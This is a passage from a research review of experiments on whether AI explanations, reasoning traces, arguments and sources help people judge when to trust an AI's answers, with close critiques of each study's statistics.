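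The same form of explanation can prove some answers but not others. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence confirming this in a trusted encyclopedia, that sentence is enough to settle the question. A highlighted sentence in a film review can't settle what the reviewer thought overall, because the rest of the review may contradict it. The source also has to be reliable, since a sentence from an unknown website proves only that the claim appears there.

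Fok and Weld suggest two variations on the maze task to show how much proof people need. In the first, the AI highlights only 90% of the route, which might still make checking easy enough to help. In the second, the maze has three exits and the question is which is closest. A valid route to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Showing the shortest route to all three would let the person compare them. Neither prediction comes from an experiment, but both illustrate that an explanation has to address the question being asked.

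There are also tasks where checking an explanation can prove an answer right but not wrong. A valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but a proposed route that crosses a wall doesn't prove there is no way out, since another route might exist.

Research on human groups offers a parallel. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found in 1986 that a group could solve a mathematical problem if just one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. The other members need to know enough to recognize a correct solution, even if they couldn't have found it. People can usually recognize a valid route through a maze, but they may not be able to recognize the right profession in an ambiguous biography or the right diagnosis in a scan.

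To support their account, Fok and Weld classify 29 comparisons from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They look for complementary performance, which means that people using the AI do better than either people or the AI alone. People achieved it in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced it. People did achieve it in three of those, but they did equally well without explanations, using just the AI's answers and confidence scores.

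The pattern is striking, but the classification is open to question. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, and that judgment isn't always obvious. They decided that written arguments about law-school questions didn't allow it but interactive explanations from language models did. A stricter test would have other people rate how verifiable each explanation is before they learn the results.

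Later evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples or did both, in an experiment with 274 people. None of them improved reliance compared with the AI's advice alone, and explanations with examples made people more likely to follow wrong advice. This fits Fok and Weld's theory if neither kind of explanation let people verify the answer. But in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps helped factory workers even though they didn't prove that a product was faulty. Fok and Weld can accommodate this, because they treat verifiability as a matter of degree and allow that making verification easier may be enough. However, applying that idea more broadly makes their theory harder to disprove.

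*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper co-written by Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, proposes that researchers specify the decision an explanation is supposed to improve, then use statistical decision theory to calculate the range of performance possible on the task. This could show, before an experiment begins, whether even a perfect reader would benefit from the explanation.

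For many important decisions, no explanation can prove that the AI's answer is right at the time someone has to act on it. A loan officer can check a caretaker's income against a payslip, but nothing on the screen can show whether the caretaker will repay the loan. Of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default. An explanation can still help the officer spot a false premise, such as an income with an extra zero, but finding no such error doesn't show that the prediction is right.

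## Do rewards, time pressure and personal disposition change who checks?

In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned a larger bonus. If rewards can change how often people defer, deadlines might too. Some people may defer more than others in the same situation because they trust AI more, dislike effortful thinking or know less about the subject.

### Paying people to work without the AI

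The maze bonus rewarded correct answers however people reached them, whereas Holstein and colleagues paid people extra for finding the answer without the AI. Their 180 online participants identified objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels, but no explanation. They could accept the answer or go to a second screen, where the AI's answer no longer appeared, and choose a category themselves. Everyone had five minutes for up to 30 pictures.

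The researchers chose ten pictures that people usually got right and the AI got wrong, ten where the AI did better than people, and ten where the two did about equally well. Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes. One of these, the targeted scheme, paid a bonus only on the half of the pictures where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Standard pay | Bonus on every picture | Targeted bonus |
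|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for solving a picture correctly | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI was unsure, otherwise 3p |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
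| Pictures completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, by 1.59 standard deviations when every picture carried a bonus and by 1.34 when only some did. But the bonus on every picture kept the pay for solving one correctly at 6p and halved the pay for accepting a correct AI answer, so people may have been avoiding a pay cut as much as pursuing a reward.

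Accuracy changed much less, with the groups differing overall by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The most promising result is a gain of about 7 percentage points under the targeted bonus on pictures where people usually beat the AI, but that is only a quarter of a standard deviation.

The paper reports all of these differences as statistically significant, but its tests make them look far more certain than they are. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, and the calculation seems to have counted this weight as additional participants. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation has a p-value of about 0.17, so the 7-point gain could easily be due to chance, although the drop in acceptance is too large for chance to explain.

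The weighting also affects the acceptance rates, because it gives the most influence to people who accepted almost everything or almost nothing. With a bonus on every picture, the overall rate of 13.0% is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of picture (15.4%, 17.7% and 29.7%), which couldn't happen with a simple average. Averaging the three kinds equally gives about 48% under standard pay, 21% with a bonus on every picture and 33% with the targeted bonus. The effect is still large, but smaller than in the headline figures.

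### Collecting the bonus without doing the work

Some participants chose to solve a picture and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. People's own answers matched the AI's 45.4% of the time with a bonus on every picture, compared with 31.8% under the targeted bonus and 17.3% under standard pay. A match can also be honest agreement, and people who solve more pictures will agree with the AI more often. But several participants said they had copied the answer for the money. One said that when the AI's answer supported their own view, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

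Accuracy on the pictures where the AI usually beats people also points to copying. With a bonus on every picture, people accepted the AI's answer on only 29.7% of these pictures, down from 73.4% under standard pay. Yet their accuracy rose slightly, when it should have fallen if they had been working alone.

In theory, a bonus of the right size would make people defer only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are. In the model of accepting or solving, that bonus equals the effort of solving divided by the person's chance of being right. The loan officer is right 85% of the time and solving takes an effort of 0.2, so the bonus would be about 0.24. A larger bonus would make the officer reject advice from an AI more accurate than they are.

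Holstein and colleagues probably set their bonus too high for this reason. They assumed that each picture took 20 seconds to solve, and chose an amount that would make solving everything pay as well as accepting everything. But people who could earn a bonus on every picture completed about 27 in 300 seconds, or one every 11 seconds. An employer would face the same difficulty, because effort and skill vary between people and tasks.

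The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported more mental strain. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures completed gives about 15 correct pictures per person, compared with 16 under standard pay and 17 with a bonus on every picture. Whether the targeted bonus is an improvement therefore depends on whether the employer cares more about accuracy or about the number of correct decisions made in the time available.

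### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Holstein's participants saw no explanations, so the bonuses could only encourage them to do the task themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested rewards and deadlines with a chatbot that gave reasons. They studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one piece of arithmetic while the person remains in charge of the reasoning.

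Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each question, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, along with a short rationale.

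The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it, and how accurate they were without it.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (359 people) | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Study 2 (485 people), no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Study 3 (450 people), no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
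| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

In the first study, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions and followed about four in five of its wrong answers. The four-in-five figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to reach the same wrong answers by themselves. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it were right 31.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for people without access. If the chatbot made a difference only when people consulted it, it turned about 27 of every 100 answers from right to wrong on the questions where they consulted it and it was wrong. Most of the other wrong answers people took from it would probably have been wrong anyway.

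Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Its rationales may have contributed to this increase, but no group saw its answers without them, so the studies don't show whether the rationales made people more willing to follow it.

They also don't show how much people checked. Shaw and Nave count following a wrong answer as surrender even if the person examined the rationale or had already thought of the same answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that the experiments didn't test whether a chatbot's human-like features cause the behavior. The three studies agree closely and cover laboratory and online participants, but they all use the same seven questions.

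### Thirty seconds to answer

The cost-benefit account seems to predict that people will defer more under time pressure, because checking takes time. In the second study, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate, with or without the chatbot. But they didn't consult it more often (49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% without a limit), and they followed its wrong answers about as often as they did without the limit.

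The deadline mainly made it harder for people to correct the chatbot. Shaw and Nave pooled the three studies and looked at questions where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected its answer and found the right one on only 6.2% of these questions, about 12 percentage points less than usual. They rejected its answer but still got the question wrong on 13.8%, about 8 points more than usual. Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased surrender, because the odds of following the chatbot rather than correcting it roughly tripled. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from almost no change to a tenfold increase. The odds could also have risen only because fewer people found the right answer.

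Deferring to this chatbot also took time. People had to open it, ask a question, read the reply and type in an answer within 30 seconds. Shaw and Nave counted an answer as wrong if time ran out, which may be partly why people seemed to follow fewer of the chatbot's right answers under pressure. In most of the experiments with explanations, the AI's answer is already on the screen and accepting it takes a moment, so a deadline could have a stronger effect on checking.

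### Payment and feedback together

In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. Some also learned after every question whether they had been right. With both payment and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0%. They followed its right answers slightly more often too, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of all its answers.

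The odds of following a wrong answer fell by a factor of about 3, similar to the factor of 2.5 for the larger bonus in the mazes. But people in the mazes received no feedback during the test, whereas Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment. Payment makes mistakes more expensive, while feedback shows people that the chatbot is often wrong, which could make them rely on it less even if they earned nothing. Feedback also warns them that the obvious answer may be wrong. Separating these effects would take two more groups, one with only payment and one with only feedback.

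People who received payment and feedback also did much better on a question they had to answer without the chatbot, with accuracy rising from 42.4% to 64.2%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from thinking harder about the questions rather than from examining the chatbot's reasons. Even with payment and regular evidence of the chatbot's mistakes, people followed more than half of its wrong answers.

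### Trust, intelligence and enjoyment of thinking

Shaw and Nave also measured participants' trust in AI with three questions, their need for cognition with five, and their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) with a two-minute test. The table shows how the odds changed for someone one standard deviation above average on each measure. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved.

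| | Consulting the chatbot (Study 1) | Following its wrong answers (Study 1) | Following any of its answers (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 2.5 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) |

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when they did. However, they answered the trust questions after using the chatbot, so these figures don't show that trust came first. Someone who had just accepted its answers and felt confident about them may have reported more trust as a result.

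People who enjoy effortful thinking, or have a high "need for cognition", consulted the chatbot less often in the first study, and the second found a similar but non-significant tendency. Once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it in either study. The rule-of-thumb account expects such people to examine an explanation more carefully, but in these studies the trait may have affected whether people asked for the chatbot's answer more than how they judged it.

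The combined analysis seems to support that account more. When the chatbot was wrong, people with a higher need for cognition had about half the odds of following it rather than rejecting it and finding the right answer. People with higher fluid intelligence showed a similar pattern. But this comparison leaves out people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave another wrong one, so it reflects skill at the questions as well as willingness to check. The combined analysis also had far more data than either study alone, so the separate studies may have missed a moderate effect.

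The first study also measured how much people dislike uncertainty and want a definite answer. Those who scored higher had about twice the odds of following the chatbot after consulting it, but the estimate is imprecise, and the later studies didn't include this measure.

### When the person knows the subject

Knowledge of the subject should protect people under both accounts of deference, because experts are better able to examine an explanation and need less effort to do so. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of AI advice on the public and on doctors.

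In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when shown without an explanation and by 21.1 points when a language model explained them. People who deferred completely, and so followed the wrong predictions too, had been less accurate before seeing the AI's advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else).

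In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's view that the difference arises because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's explanation with it, whereas non-experts may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

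This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The physicians' task was much harder than the public's, and without the AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have deferred without losing accuracy.

A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 13. This difference still partly reflects skill, because a student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but can't find the right one also counts as deferential.

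Specialists can also abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw a language model's answer with sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

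These physicians had to judge the sources before they could continue, so they engaged with the evidence at least somewhat. Their expertise and engagement still didn't reliably protect them from a wrong answer that seemed well supported. But Chanda and colleagues didn't control which sources seemed convincing. A physician already persuaded by the model's answer may have judged its sources more generously, in which case the sources weren't what changed their mind.

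Explanations can help specialists too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

Experts sometimes notice that an explanation is wrong and defer anyway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of clinicians who saw AI explanations that conflicted with known medical facts. Some trusted the system more than their own judgment, concluding that "the model must know something I don't".

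### Answering for the decision

Professionals usually have to answer for their decisions, but online workers rarely do. The best-known experiments on accountability come from older research on automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation-related errors in a simulated flight task when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In earlier research with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that externally imposed accountability had no clear effect, but pilots who already felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it. Neither experiment involved AI explanations, so they don't show whether accountability would lead people to study an explanation or just to look at the instruments more often.

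Shaw and Nave leave accountability to future experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' mathematics work, comes closer to the question. It found a pattern of AI use and lost learning that varied with supervision, and interprets this as cognitive surrender. But a supervisor may stop students from opening a chatbot rather than make them check its answers.

Accountability could also encourage deference. Lack and colleagues note that the law judges clinicians by what a reasonable physician would have done. If most doctors follow a widely used tool, one who wrongly overrides it may find the decision harder to defend than one who wrongly follows it. People who expect blame for overriding the AI have a reason to accept its answer even when they doubt it.

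Bonus experiments can't settle which of these pressures is stronger. Random assignment makes them good evidence that changing what people earn can change how often they defer, with the same task and the same AI, but they don't show how much a hospital or a bank would have to change to get the same result. Holstein's participants could gain or lose a few pence per picture in a single session, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A doctor has far more reason to avoid a mistake, but also has less time for each case and may not learn the outcome for months. Holstein and colleagues add that careers, working relationships and professional commitment motivate people in ways the study's payments didn't capture.

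They suggest trying such bonuses in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where organizations often record individual decisions and can later see which were right. But many workers in these fields receive a fixed salary, and a manager who pays extra for independent judgment would still need a way to tell it from a copied answer.

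## Do language models' written explanations make checking easier?

In the maze experiments, the researchers had to design explanations that made wrong answers easy to spot. A language model's explanation might also make checking easier, since it may contain a calculation the reader can repeat or a fact they can look up. But a model can write a page of reasons for almost any answer in seconds, and it can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a supporting paragraph every time, and only 3 of the 12 paragraphs for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

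These explanations also tend to be long, so they take longer to check. A reader who doesn't check them may take their length and fluency as signs of competence, much as in the explainability heuristic. The explanations also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Text that doesn't match the computation

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) offer an analogy in which you solve a problem on a whiteboard while your memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed to carry on, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out much of your mental arithmetic. Someone who read the board afterwards could easily misunderstand how you had solved the problem.

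A language model also works in short steps, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Only the text so far carries information from one step to the next, so a reasoning trace helps the model continue. Some training methods reward only the final answer and don't require the trace to be a complete or accurate account of the computation. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant text still answered correctly.

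Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the computation behind the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from whether an explanation makes sense to readers and whether it helps them achieve their goals. An explanation can help people check an answer without being faithful, as the highlighted routes in the maze experiments did.

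Faithfulness matters more when readers can't verify the answer from the text alone. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation discusses only income. The loan officer checks the income, finds it correct and never learns about the postcode. A flawed trace can also precede a right answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research that found only a loose connection between the correctness of a trace and that of its answer.

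Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and 9 of them took its responses to describe, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. Lack and colleagues argue that step-by-step text makes a system look like a capable reasoner, and that people defer to it if they also think it knows more than they do. Even a status label such as "planning" or "evaluating" might add to this impression. Lack and colleagues offer no experiment of their own, and they accept that step-by-step text doesn't necessarily increase deference.

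### Longer explanations and greater confidence

The evidence about length is better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 179 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The questions came from academic exams and trivia quizzes. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest came with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

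People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The average was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

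The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were a better guide to which answers were right. They separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 75% to 78%, compared with 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations in a related experiment.

Wording could convey some of the missing information about the model's confidence. People were less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure". Among cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

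Even so, people's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so they could suspect a mistake but not correct it. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far weaker than current ones. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but readers might respond to length similarly.

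### Traces, summaries and one-sided arguments

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* is the most direct comparison of the explanations that chatbots now show. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

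The researchers divided people into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. The fourth saw an argument that another model had written afterwards to support the answer. The fifth saw arguments both for and against it.

The paper gives each group's accuracy and the share of right answers the group accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. With full traces, for example, people accepted 76.0% of right answers and were accurate 60.4% of the time. They must therefore have rejected 44.8% of wrong answers and accepted about 55%, which is their overreliance. The table gives the same calculation for every group, along with the paper's own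 measure, "false trust".

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The two measures rank the groups differently. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it falls when people accept more right answers, even if they catch no more mistakes. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, for a false trust of 47%. Those who read an argument for the answer would accept 75 right ones and 58 wrong ones, so their false trust would be lower, at 44%, even though they accepted more wrong answers.

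The paper says that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in its own figures false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. Overreliance fits the claim a little better, because it was highest with one-sided arguments, but it hardly changed with traces. The paper also reports overreliance directly, at 54.0% with traces and 54.2% without. Its reported figures differ from the calculated ones by about a point at most.

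The groups are also too small to show reliable differences between most of these conditions. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap between two groups. Even the largest gap in overreliance, 58% against 47%, could be due to chance, and the paper's results include no significance tests. The 15-point rise in how often people accepted right answers when shown traces is less likely to be due to chance, but it is one of many comparisons, and each person contributed several judgments.

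None of the explanations in the study made people good at this task. Their accuracy ranged from 54% to 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces. Yet the arguments had no connection with how DeepSeek R1 had produced its answers. When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be right 87% of the time, but only 56% of those judgments were accurate. When they found it unhelpful, 67% of their judgments were accurate. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so someone who had just accepted an answer may have rated its trace as more helpful.

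### Arguments for and against

Participants in that study overrelied least when they saw two-sided explanations. An earlier experiment suggests that these explanations also have a drawback. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

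| What people saw besides the claim | People's accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | People's accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read arguments on both sides did 21 points better than people who read a single explanation when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, and 14 points worse when it was right. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy, two-sided explanations lower overall accuracy by about 6 points. If these differences stayed the same, they would raise accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than 40% of the time. Experiments in which half of the answers are wrong, like the one with exam problems, therefore favor two-sided explanations.

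Presenting both sides also removes the verdict, so people have to decide which argument is better. But a model can make up evidence for the weaker side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's argument against the claim correctly put Torre fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader who didn't know the ranking couldn't tell which of the two confident paragraphs was right.

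Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the same verdict twice, which revealed the answer to people. A model that argued better for false claims would remove this clue.

Arguments against an answer can also be too vague to expose a mistake. In the study with exam problems, the AI gave the right value for one integral. The argument against its answer was that someone might mishandle a substitution or get a sign wrong, but it didn't identify an error in the solution. Such warnings apply to almost any calculation, so they could make people more suspicious without helping them see which answers to reject.

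Single explanations saved time. People took about one minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages, and reached about the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%). But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

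### Finding the faulty step

The layout of an explanation might matter as much as its content. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* tested this with 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only problems where every version reached the right answer. They inserted one mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Participants had to find the faulty step or say there wasn't one.

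The table leaves out the sixth format, a direct answer.

| Format of the solution | People who liked it best | Faulty step found | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Trace chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |

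People found the mistake in almost every plain trace but in just over half of solutions that began with a plan. The plan may draw attention away from the step that needs checking, because it adds text that looks organized but contains none of the calculations.

The paper concludes that people prefer plans and solutions divided into smaller problems but check plain traces better. The evidence for the preference is thin, since 13 people chose plans, 11 chose smaller problems and 11 chose plain traces. People were also nearly as good at finding mistakes with smaller problems as with plain traces. Smaller problems led to more false alarms, but going by the percentages, each format had only about 25 judgments of correct solutions, so the difference is roughly three false alarms. People found more of the mistakes with plain traces than with plans, and that gap is too large to attribute to chance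 so easily.

The formats also differed in the mix of mistakes to find, because for factual questions the researchers inserted mistakes only into the template format and the series of smaller problems.

These results seem to contradict the study with exam problems, where traces barely helped people reject wrong answers, but the traces and tasks differed. In the format study, GPT-5's solutions averaged about four steps, and many of the problems needed only school arithmetic or simple logic. Participants also knew they were looking for a faulty step, and each altered solution contained exactly one. In the exam study, DeepSeek R1's traces could run to a page or more of advanced mathematics, with false starts and repeated checks. A short trace that the reader understands can make checking easy, like the highlighted route in a maze, but checking a long one on an unfamiliar subject may take as much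 skill as solving the problem.

### Explanations with sources

Sources give readers something to check besides the model's own text. In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three web links, both or neither. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages. In a pilot test, most people had answered these questions wrongly without help.

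| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Even the best combination scored less than 3 points above the 50% people would have got by accepting every answer. The questions also caused much of the overreliance, because they tended to mislead people even without an AI.

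Explanations also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. This fell to 28% when Theta added an explanation.

Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though the text below the answer contained the figures to disprove it. They accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves.

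People opened at least one link for only about a quarter of the answers that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open links. Lack and colleagues cite a figure of fewer than 1% for searchers who click through from Google's AI summaries to check the source.

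Far more people look at evidence when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents for each claim behind buttons on the same screen as the AI's verdict, its stated certainty and any explanation. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Among the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

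This time, explanations didn't significantly increase overreliance. People used 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation and 39.5% with one that argued for the verdict. When the explanation instead described why the AI was uncertain, they used 32.1%. The experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points, about the size of the effect Kim and colleagues found. Overreliance was much lower overall, but this doesn't show that the documents were better than links, because people could ask for more research without having to work out the right answer. The AI also stated its certainty, and people used its verdicts less often when its certainty was low.

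People read less of the evidence when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one. This fits the cost-benefit account, because a summary reduces the expected gain from opening the original. Reading less may even be efficient when the summary is accurate, but it means that adding an explanation can make people less likely to check the evidence behind it.

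Participants also judged evidence by its appearance. The researchers had removed source names, so some people looked for signs of reliability in the writing and trusted documents with statistics more. Giving people evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that they will examine it systematically.

### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Developers routinely measure how often a model is right, but not whether readers can tell when it is wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this called error verifiability. A rater first judges whether the AI's answer is right without seeing a justification. The measure then records, for each of four groups of answers, how often raters judge correctly once they can read the justification.

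| | Rater was wrong without the justification | Rater was right without the justification |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer is wrong | 40% judged correctly | 80% judged correctly |
| AI's answer is right | 70% judged correctly | 95% judged correctly |

The score is the simple average of the four, here about 0.71. Someone who accepts every answer gets 0% in the top row and 100% in the bottom row, for a score of 0.5, however accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that person's ordinary accuracy would be 90%.

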